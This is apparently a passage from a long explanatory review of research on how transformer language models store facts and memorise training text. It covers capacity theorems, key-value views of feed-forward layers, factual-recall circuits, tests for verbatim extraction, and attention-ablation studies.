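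An attention layer can solve the task without any feed-forward layer. Its heads pick out the two relevant tokens, "France" and "capital". From "France" they retrieve a blend of every answer about France, perhaps Paris, the euro and the president's name, and from "capital" they retrieve a blend of all capitals. Only Paris is in both blends, so it has the highest total. The assumption that relations don't share answers guarantees that only one answer is in both.

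Alternatively, attention can add the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the nonlinear feed-forward layer can then associate the sum with an answer.

The theorems give conditions under which suitable weights exist. In the table, d is the number of entries in a token's vector, m is the number of hidden entries in the feed-forward layer, and H is the number of attention heads, each with vectors of d_h entries.

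| Memory | What it stores | Size that is enough | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One d × d matrix | N pairs | d² ≳ N | No two inputs share an output |
| Feed-forward layer | N pairs | md ≳ N | None on shared outputs |
| One attention layer | SR facts | d ≳ the larger of R and D; Hd_h ≳ S + R | Relations don't share answers |
| Attention, then feed-forward | SR facts | Hd_h ≳ S + R; md ≳ SR; m ≳ the most facts with the same answer | As above; the layer's nonlinear function is a polynomial of high enough degree |

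The sign ≳ means "at least about", ignoring logarithmic factors. In the last row, d must also exceed a minimum of logarithmic size. All four results assume random, independent token vectors of length 1 and hold with high probability over the choice of vectors.

Capacity therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If the vectors had to be exactly orthogonal, one matrix could store only d pairs. No design can store much more than these, because perfect recall of N random pairs with M possible outputs takes at least N log M bits.

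The theorems show that either attention or feed-forward layers can store all the facts, so they give no reason to treat feed-forward layers as the natural place for them. When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on 32 subjects and 32 relations, more attention weights could make up for fewer feed-forward weights, provided that attention could still pick out the relevant tokens. The researchers leave open whether large language models use similar constructions.

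Nichani and colleagues also prove that a simplified model with many more subjects than relations learns the relation first, meaning it learns what kind of answer to give before it learns the correct one. For a while, it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. They call this a hallucination stage.

For arbitrary sequences of tokens, the proven capacity is much lower. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) shows that one attention layer can memorise at least Hd_h + d associations between a sequence and its next token. In the usual design Hd_h equals d, which gives about 24,000 associations for a layer of GPT-3's width. The real limit is probably higher, because the small models in the paper's experiments stored more than the bound guarantees.

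### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that the formula for such a layer is almost the same as the one for attention:

$$\text{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of the input x with every key, sets negative results to zero (the function f), multiplies each value by its key's result, and adds them up. The layer has no softmax, so the results need not sum to one. A more important difference from attention is that the keys and values are fixed weights, while an attention head computes new ones for every prompt.

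Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of a key's passages, and found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in lower layers generally responded to wording, while those in upper layers responded to topics.

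The values look much less like stored continuations. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that actually came next in the key's strongest training passage. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, and in the upper layers they matched at most 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but a table of passages and their next words would match close to 100% of the time. The low rate in the lower layers may partly reflect the method, which treats every value as if it belonged to the final layer.

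A single prompt also activates hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its values. So a feed-forward layer can respond to familiar patterns and still produce a top prediction that none of its stored values gives on its own.

More recent work still describes the layers this way. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) calls attention a short-term memory of the context and the feed-forward layer a persistent, long-term one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward values with the output of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train separately to break a model's vectors into meaningful parts. Attention heads also have trained weights that contain facts, so the division between short-term and long-term memory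 is too simple.

### Recalling a capital city

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The researchers tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly, and switched off parts of the model to see which mattered. The process they found has three steps, illustrated here with "The capital of France is".

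1. *The model gathers information about France.* At the last token of the subject, the early feed-forward layers add many related ideas to the residual stream. By the upper layers, almost half of the 50 tokens that the stream most strongly suggests come from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%. Switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%, so attention plays a minor part here.
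2. *The relation reaches the last position.* Attention moves the information that the sentence asks for a capital to "is", where the model will make its prediction. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35–45%.
3. *Attention extracts the answer.* In later layers, the last position attends to "France", and attention heads pick out Paris from everything gathered there. Blocking this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

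In the third step, the attention heads help select the answer as well as move it. In GPT-2, the attention output at the last position pointed to the final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward output. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's stream suggested, so the heads did much of the selecting.

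Geva and colleagues also examined the heads' value-output matrices. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's matrix already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer as one of its ten strongest associations. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2, and some heads held hundreds of them. To that extent attention does recall learned facts, but it recalls them as links between tokens, which can't be read as training passages.

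Some heads supply only part of the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to a word like "capital" and make many capitals more probable, largely regardless of the country. This resembles one half of the attention-only construction by Nichani and colleagues, and it explains why wrong capitals often appear among a model's top candidates. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

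The layers that matter most for recalling a fact also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject until the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored the original output of one component at a time. Restoring early feed-forward layers did most to recover the answer in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention layers did most in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a small DeepSeek model.

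In a second test, Choe and colleagues corrupted the outputs of those early attention layers in the Qwen and DeepSeek models but, unlike in the first test, saw little effect. They concluded that the corruption had not suppressed attention properly, and a third test, in which they set the outputs to zero, supported the first result. That result is plausible but not settled, and it may apply to only one model family, since the DeepSeek model is based on Qwen.

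### Heads for stored facts and heads for the prompt

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions using retrieved text. It distinguishes attention heads that follow the instructions and find relevant information in the prompt ("in-context heads") from those that store knowledge about how entities are related ("parametric heads").

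*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports a small set of prompt-reading heads in every long-context model it examined. The heads are already present after pretraining, and later versions of a model use the same ones.

Other heads represent the task itself. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for function vector heads in two kinds of task, one that draws on stored knowledge and one that requires understanding the prompt. The two kinds of task activated different heads in every model except a version of Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The heads for stored knowledge were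 also more consistent from task to task.

Because of this separation, researchers can in principle tell the two sources apart by intervening on the model, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

### Freezing parts before training

These studies all examined trained models, whereas Dong and colleagues froze some components at their random starting values and trained the rest, to see which abilities the model could still learn. One task was to learn 262,144 associations, each with one of 512 possible answers. The pairs were random, so the model could only memorise them. Specifying one of 512 answers takes 9 bits, so one can calculate how many bits the model stored per trained parameter.

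| Model | Associations recalled | Bits per trained parameter | Lookup in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Queries and keys frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Random, fixed attention shares | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

Finding information in the prompt is the clearest form of "lookup" in a transformer, and it depends on trained attention, while most memorisation depends on trained feed-forward layers. Without trained feed-forward layers, a model can still find information in the prompt perfectly but loses most of the learned associations. When its attention is random and fixed instead, it retains two-thirds of the associations but can hardly find anything in the prompt.

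Attention still helps with memorisation. Freezing the queries and keys removes only about 8% of the trainable parameters, yet recall drops from 100% to 69%. The full model's figure of 2.98 is a lower bound, because the model had learned every pair and might have been able to store more. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two components work together.

Attention uses queries and keys for matching, yet the model reaches 97% on prompt lookup with both frozen because the token vectors and the other weights can still change during training. The model learns to write information into the residual stream in a form that the random queries and keys happen to match, and induction heads still form.

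These models were small, with under 800,000 trainable parameters in the memorisation test, and were trained on artificial tasks. The results show which components a model needs in order to learn to memorise, but not where a large model has stored a particular fact.

### Facts stored as a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that memory is more than the table described so far, which holds only the pairs the model saw in training. In their experiments, models that memorised individual links also learned how distant items were related, although no training example contained this information.

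The researchers used a graph in which many separate chains of equal length run outwards from one central node. Each node is an arbitrary token. The model learned every link in the graph, one pair of neighbours at a time. For 75% of the chains, it also learned to name the first node when given the last. They then gave the model the last node of each remaining chain.

On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the model's accuracy on the unseen chains reached up to 100%. One would expect a model using a table to fail, because it would have to do up to ten lookups in a row to work back along the chain, without writing anything down. The training data doesn't show the intermediate steps for this task, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

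The explanation lies in the token vectors. In a table, they are arbitrary labels, and the matrix between them stores the links. The two ways of scoring a pair of tokens u and v are

$$\text{table: }\;\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v)\qquad\qquad\text{geometry: }\;\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

where Φ(u) is the vector for u. In the second formula, the vectors themselves contain the information. If all the nodes in one chain have vectors near (1, 0) and those in another have vectors near (0, 1), the last node of the first chain scores about 1 with its own first node and about 0 with the other chain's. Training never paired these nodes, but a single comparison now gives the right answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this clustering in transformers, and also in Mamba, so it does not depend on attention.

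They also tested several obvious explanations for why a model would build such a map, and none of them worked:

- *The task required it.* The map also formed when they trained models only on single links, with no questions about whole chains.
- *A table would not fit.* With the token vectors frozen, the same architectures memorised small graphs as tables.
- *A table is harder to learn.* On small graphs, a table took two training steps and a map about 100.
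- *A map is more compact.* For sparse graphs like this one, a table takes at most about twice as much storage.

In a simpler two-layer model, the researchers observed that gradient descent tends to favour the broad structure of a graph over its details, which may be part of the answer. The maps in that model were cleaner than those in transformers, so they suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

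The capacity theorems do not account for this effect because they assume random vectors that training cannot change. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors in their own models, the models could no longer learn to connect the ends of the chains. The theorems are still a reasonable guide to how many separate facts a model can hold. The table picture is insufficient when facts are connected, though Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it is sufficient for unrelated facts.

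The unseen chains matter most for the sceptic's claim. The model memorised every link, but its answers for these chains were not among its training examples, so they meet the standard for computation set out earlier. So far the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and results on similar reasoning in ordinary language are mixed.

If language models do store connected facts this way, removing one fact could disturb others, because the same vectors encode many relationships. Two unrelated things can also have vectors that are close together, and the model may then output a link between them that appears nowhere in its training data.

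## Testing whether an output was memorised

A model can store the link between France and Paris without storing any particular paragraph that mentions it. To test whether the weights hold such a paragraph word for word, researchers try to get the model to reproduce it. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes this reproduction, called extraction, from memorisation, which is an imprint of the training text on the weights that is strong enough to reproduce the text. Successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt proves little, since a different prompt might have worked.

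### The standard test on an invented passage

In the standard test, a passage is extractable if the model, given the first part, reproduces the rest exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Each part is usually 50 tokens long, or about 37 words.

Suppose a model's training data included this passage from an invented local history. The opening and the continuation, which is in italics, are each 50 tokens long.

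> The harbour board had argued about the light for eleven years and two wrecks before it voted the money. The lamp at Corran Head first burned on the evening of 3 March 1871, in fog so thick that nobody saw it. Its keeper, *Elspeth Rowe, kept a tally of passing ships on the back of the kitchen door, and when the door rotted in 1904 the parish paid a schoolmaster to copy all 11,206 strokes into a ledger.*

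The prompt contains neither the keeper's name nor the number of strokes, so an induction head could not have copied them from it. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduces the whole passage except for one word, writing "schoolteacher" instead of "schoolmaster". The passage therefore fails the test, although nobody could have guessed the name and the 11,206 strokes.

In ordinary use, the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The chance of drawing the exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, each given everything before it:

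$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}P(\text{token}_t\mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

Suppose the model splits "schoolmaster" into "school" and "master", and after "school" gives "master" a probability of 0.4 and "teacher" 0.5. If each of the other 49 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the probability p of generating the exact text is 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.15. Roughly one sample in seven would be an exact copy, but greedy decoding would never produce one because it would choose "teacher". If "schoolteacher" also counts, and the rest of the sentence is equally probable after it, the chance rises to 0.33. A single run of the model over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so p can be calculated for the exact text without drawing any samples.

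### How the settings change the count

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding did not give the exact text, but sampling would give it 14.3% of the time. Sampling had at least a 71.6% chance of giving a continuation within five token edits of the exact text, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token.

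They also ran all four versions of the test on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. For sampling, they called a passage extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%.

| Decoding | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

The share of passages reported as memorised by this model could therefore be 0.6% or more than four times that, depending on whether near matches count. Looser matching alone does not explain the higher figure, because the rate for passages from after the end of training stayed near zero under every version of the test. Many near matches differ only trivially from the original, such as by a space after a dash. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages were extractable only when near matches counted, and 1,289 of those had no chance of being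 reproduced exactly.

A threshold of 0.1% is strict for a 50-token continuation. The continuation reaches it only if its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of at least about 87%, and ordinary prose rarely has an average near that.

Prompt length matters at least as much. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. More context makes the right continuation more probable, but only up to a point, and some passages in the books they tested could not be extracted at any prompt length. From a novel published after the model's training, they extracted nothing but the copyright notice at any prompt length. Longer prompts therefore seem to uncover memorised text without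 creating false matches, although the tester has to supply more of the book.

### Ruling out a good guess

A longer continuation makes the test harder to pass, and it also reduces the risk of the main error, counting text as memorised when the model could have predicted it without having trained on it. After "kept a tally of passing ships on", a model that had never trained on the Corran Head passage might give "the" a probability of 0.6, "back" 0.1, "of" 0.95 and "the" 0.9. It would produce "the back of the" about once in twenty attempts. If its average probability over all 50 tokens were 0.1, it would produce the full continuation once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. The trained model's 15% is far too high to explain unless it had trained on the passage.

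The ideal control is a second model, trained in the same way but without the passage. Since that is expensive, researchers often test the same model on text it wasn't trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after its training. With greedy decoding and 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been correct guesses. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only newer passage behind the 0.04% had a copy in the training data.

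The same comparison shows when a prompt supplies the answer. When asked to repeat a text from the prompt, the chat version of the model reproduced 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of new ones. A tester who tried only the training passages might have mistaken the 70.1% for evidence of memorisation.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu and colleagues reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. They prompted the models with detailed summaries of short excerpts and generated 100 outputs for each excerpt. A word in the book counted as covered if any output contained it in a matching run of at least five words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper objects that a capable model can produce such runs from the summary alone. For example, a model told that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down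 to the marsh may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which would be an eight-word match if the book used the same words. Liu and colleagues did discount five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but that would not exclude this match.

In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the method gave coverage of 20–51% even though no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its own excerpt. The longest match, of around 460 words, was certainly memorised. It is unknown how much of the 85–90% was also memorised, because Liu and colleagues did not run the method on books published after the models were trained.

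For a single book, the closest available control may be a later book by the same author. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel. They removed quotations from older sources from the new book, then looked for its most probable 50-token stretch, which had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ under Llama 3.1 70B. Stretches with a higher probability made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. By the same method, the share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* had only one such stretch.

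Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be almost certain to appear once, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractably memorised only if it beats the control and a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce it. The threshold for each book comes from a single comparison book, so the figures for memorised text are less certain than their decimal places make them look.

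### Adding new passages to a model's training

These controls compare different texts, which may vary in ways nobody has noticed. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) came much closer to the ideal control in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by comparing two nearly identical models on the same text.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved copies, called checkpoints, from many stages of training. Starting from one checkpoint, they trained two models on the same data, except that for one model they replaced a few examples with new passages at regular intervals. The other model was the control. The new passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens, including news, encyclopedia articles and code, all published after the cutoff date of Pythia's training data. The researchers also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random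 order. To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and recorded the longest continuation that matched the passage exactly.

Before adding anything, Huang and colleagues examined what the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia had memorised in its original training. Most of it recurred in the corpus. About 6% of the memorised sequences were rare, and some seemed to occur only once or twice. They sorted the rare ones by hand into four kinds.

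| Kind | Share | How the model can produce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 54% | The prompt usually supplies the parts that vary | Standard program code built around a name in the prompt |
| Variants | 21% | The text is common elsewhere with other spacing, punctuation or wording | Numbered Bible verses |
| Inductive patterns | 17% | The text continues a sequence or repeats itself | Font files numbered 12, 14, 16, 18 |
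| Compositions | 8% | The prompt shows how to combine familiar pieces | Medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

In some cases, the search for exact copies had undercounted how often the text appeared in the training data. In others, a checkpoint saved before the text appeared in training could already produce it or something very close, so the model had not memorised it. Induction heads could explain many of the repeating sequences.

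To test whether a model memorises a passage after seeing it once, researchers put a passage into one batch of training examples, continued training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps. With 128 examples per batch, a 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced, at its best, about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. These are averages over 16 passages.

The experiment made memorisation easier than it would have been in Pythia's real training. The learning rate was about twice as high and the examples were shorter. The real batches contained 1,024 examples, and models memorised less of the passage when batches were larger. Models up to this size are therefore very unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure. The experiment can't rule this out for today's largest models, which are many times bigger.

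Later checkpoints, which predict text more accurately, retained longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of repetitions. A model with 2.8 billion parameters retained more after 20 repetitions than one with 160 million did after 40. Shuffled passages were harder to memorise in all but one of the comparisons. If the model simply filed each passage under its opening words, it should store random tokens as easily as English. Memorising a passage apparently draws on what the model has already learned about language.

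### How the model produces a memorised passage

Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a vector in a running model with the corresponding vector from another text. While a model was reciting, they replaced the residual stream at one prompt position in one layer with a vector from a random text, then checked whether the next recited token changed.

Many of the recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, which suggests that the prompt did not call up the passage as a single unit. A closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and the object of a sentence on its verb, much as in text that the model had never memorised. The share of tokens that depended on the prompt also fell as the recitation went on. In the Corran Head passage, the model would need the prompt to produce "Elspeth", but once it had written "on the back of the kitchen", it could probably predict "door"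 without having memorised the passage.

Where recited tokens did depend on the prompt, the necessary information was spread over several positions, and no single vector in the prompt contained the whole passage. Most of these tokens still depended on vectors from the middle layers, which encode more abstract features than the individual words. The model could still recite the passage when a word in the prompt was replaced with a synonym or a similar name, and it did so more often than when the replacement was random.

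Another experiment transferred vectors from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model. The control model already predicted about a quarter of the 2,000 recited tokens correctly without these vectors. For the others, the vectors could make it produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row.

They then tested how much of this depended on parts of the model that had changed during memorisation. In most layers, over half of the transfers that had produced the next memorised token still did so when the control model's own attention or feed-forward component processed the transferred vectors. In a few early layers only around 30% did, so those layers probably hold some of the information specific to the passages.

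The patching mostly used the 160-million-parameter model, though the 6.9-billion-parameter model depended on the prompt in a similar way. The results make it hard to separate recitation clearly from ordinary prediction, and some apparent recall may be guesswork. The difference between recall and guesswork also matters when identifying which part of the model did the recalling.

A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a passage. Huang and colleagues tested three methods for removing memorised text from GPT-Neo, a small open model. Variations on the original prompts recovered 10 to 15 more tokens on average than the originals did. For two of the methods, the variations raised the share of passages recovered in full from 22% to 56%.

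### How much models recite now

How often a model reproduces training text depends heavily on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared 200,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens from three open models with the models' complete training corpora. They counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the corpus. The comparison covered four combinations of model and corpus.

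| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The first row is the most relevant to the claim that models answer by returning stored text. More than 99% of the outputs prompted with everyday sentences contained no long passage copied verbatim, though they could still contain shorter or reworded copies. When the models recited text without a prompt, it was mostly text that exists in many copies, such as licences, program code and templates. The 41.4% figure comes from OLMo 3 32B, whose long matches were largely coding exercises.

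Even when the prompt was the opening of a training document, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs contained that document's continuation. Most long matches came from other documents, so the standard test would have missed them.

All three were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could raise or lower the rates. The sentences were also controlled test material, not a sample of what users type.

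A low average rate of memorisation can hide individual books that a model has memorised almost entirely. The study of *Beloved* covered 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that extractable passages covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the opening chapter, the model generated nearly the entire book in sequence, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

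Most of the 200 books were barely extractable from any model. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, for instance, stayed below 0.4%. Popularity seems to matter, presumably because quotations and copies of famous books are common on the web. The developers' choices seem to matter too. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

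At least one commercial model can also recite nearly whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the same *Harry Potter* book they could extract from four such models, counting only long, nearly exact passages (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They extracted 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced almost all of three other books, two of them out of copyright. Most of their experiments with other books yielded 10% or less.

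These models are now more than a year old, and Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each, so the figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a poor measure of how much of the book its weights contain.

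## Testing whether attention does the recalling

If a model recites the Corran Head passage and the controls in the previous section rule out a lucky guess, then at least part of the passage came from the weights. The sceptic claims that attention retrieved it. Researchers have tested this claim by changing or removing attention while a model recites.

Attention could be involved in reciting a passage in two ways. It *stores* the passage if the attention heads' own weights contain information specific to it, such as a link between "Corran" and "Elspeth". It *routes* information if it only carries it from one position to another, while other components contain the link. Disabling attention would stop the recitation in both cases.

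### Gradients and rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues looked for the weights involved in recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from the Pile, the model's public training data. Given the first half of each, the model reproduced the second half exactly for 442. They compared these 442 with 12,422 paragraphs on which the model made a mistake within about ten tokens.

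The researchers first replaced one token of the prompt at a time with a random one. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" made the model stop reproducing the memorised text 45 tokens early, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. On average, however, these replacements disrupted memorised paragraphs less than non-memorised ones.

Next they computed gradients, which measure how much the model's error on a paragraph would change if a given weight changed slightly. Memorised paragraphs had relatively large gradients in the lower layers, and other paragraphs in the higher ones. To find the weights that mattered specifically for memorised text, they combined two goals: making the memorised continuation less probable, and leaving the model's predictions for other paragraphs alone. By this measure, the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out most.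 (The numbering starts at zero, so this is the second layer.)

One test of the gradients was to retrain only the 0.1% of weights where they were largest. After ten training steps, the model had lost more of the memorised paragraphs than when all its weights could change, and its other continuations had changed less. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work, so the choice of weights mattered. But the chosen weights could be in any attention or feed-forward layer, so the test doesn't show that attention does the recalling, let alone head 2.

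Head 2 attends mostly to rare words. The correlation between a token's frequency and the attention the head gives it was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the paragraph. For the Corran Head passage, the signature might include "Corran" and "wrecks".

This intervention study comes closest to the sceptic's account, but the head's role in recall is only a hypothesis. A head that just passed useful cues to later layers would also attend to rare words. Stoehr and colleagues also tried activation patching, which identified other components.

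### Switching off attention layer by layer

Menta and colleagues tested attention more directly in six larger models: GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. For each family, they collected 15,000 training passages, and models of every size could recite more than 90% of them. The GPT-Neo models had to produce 50 tokens after a prompt of 150, and the Pythia models 32 tokens after a prompt of 32.

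Menta and colleagues modified one layer at a time, replacing every head's attention shares with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each position then attends only to itself. In the worked example "Aunt Sally Aunt", the shares at the third position would change from 0.053, 0.894 and 0.053 to 0, 0 and 1. The head's output would change from (0.106, 0.894) to (1, 0), so it would no longer contribute "Sally". They avoided the simpler option of setting attention's output to zero because that can make a model produce gibberish.

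In the early layers, the intervention stopped almost all recitation, but the models also became incoherent and did no better than chance on benchmarks. In the last quarter of the layers, it greatly reduced recitation and barely affected scores on the benchmarks, which covered science questions, common sense and text prediction. The paper shows these results in plots, without exact values. The effect was weaker in larger models.

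Menta and colleagues also replaced attention in a quarter of the layers at once. Exact recitation fell to nearly zero in every model, whichever quarter they chose. Replacing the last quarter lowered benchmark scores the least.

They also derived a limit on how much the intervention can change a layer's output at the last position:

$$\lVert v_{\text{identity}}-v\rVert \;\le\; (1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\epsilon$$

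Here v is the normal output and v_identity is the output after the intervention. α is the share of the position's attention that normally goes to itself, and M is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other position. The formula approximates the feed-forward layer as a matrix W. ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and ε covers the error of the approximation. If α is 0.9, the first term is a tenth of what it would be if α were 0.

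A second theorem shows that a change in one layer can grow as the next layer processes it, which may be why early interventions ruin the model. But neither result concerns memorised text, and both are upper limits, so they don't prove that early interventions cause larger changes.

Menta and colleagues conclude that memorisation comes mainly from attention in the later layers. However, exact recitation is much easier to disrupt than a benchmark score. If an intervention left each token with a 95% chance of being right, a model would complete a 32-token recitation only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), but the same small errors would rarely change its choice in a multiple-choice test. Menta and colleagues also did not intervene on the feed-forward layers, so they could not tell whether doing so would have the same effect.

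### Removing most of the heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed individual heads without using memorised passages to choose them. They gave every head an on/off switch and trained only the switches, to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then counted how many memorised passages the model could still recite.

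They measured prediction quality by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the results for 32-token continuations of 32-token prompts.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
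|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Passages recited by the full model | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| … after removing chosen heads | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| … after removing random heads | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| Perplexity of the full model | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| … after removing chosen heads | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| … after removing random heads | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

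GPT-2-XL lost 91.5% of its recitations and became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. Removing random heads reduced recitation even further but ruined the model. A badly damaged model can't recite anything, so a drop in recitation is informative only if the model still works.

The random control also shows that the choice of heads to remove affected perplexity far more than recitation. In all three models, removing a third or more of the heads stopped most recitation, whichever heads they were. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism. Their results are equally consistent with the possibility that recitation needs input from many heads.

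The counts for random head removal in GPT-2-XL may be unreliable. In a second experiment, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and removed 558 of them. Recitations fell to 1,133. The second experiment removed 171 fewer heads than the first, but the paper gives the same three counts for random removal in both, one for each prompt length. At least one set is probably a mistake.

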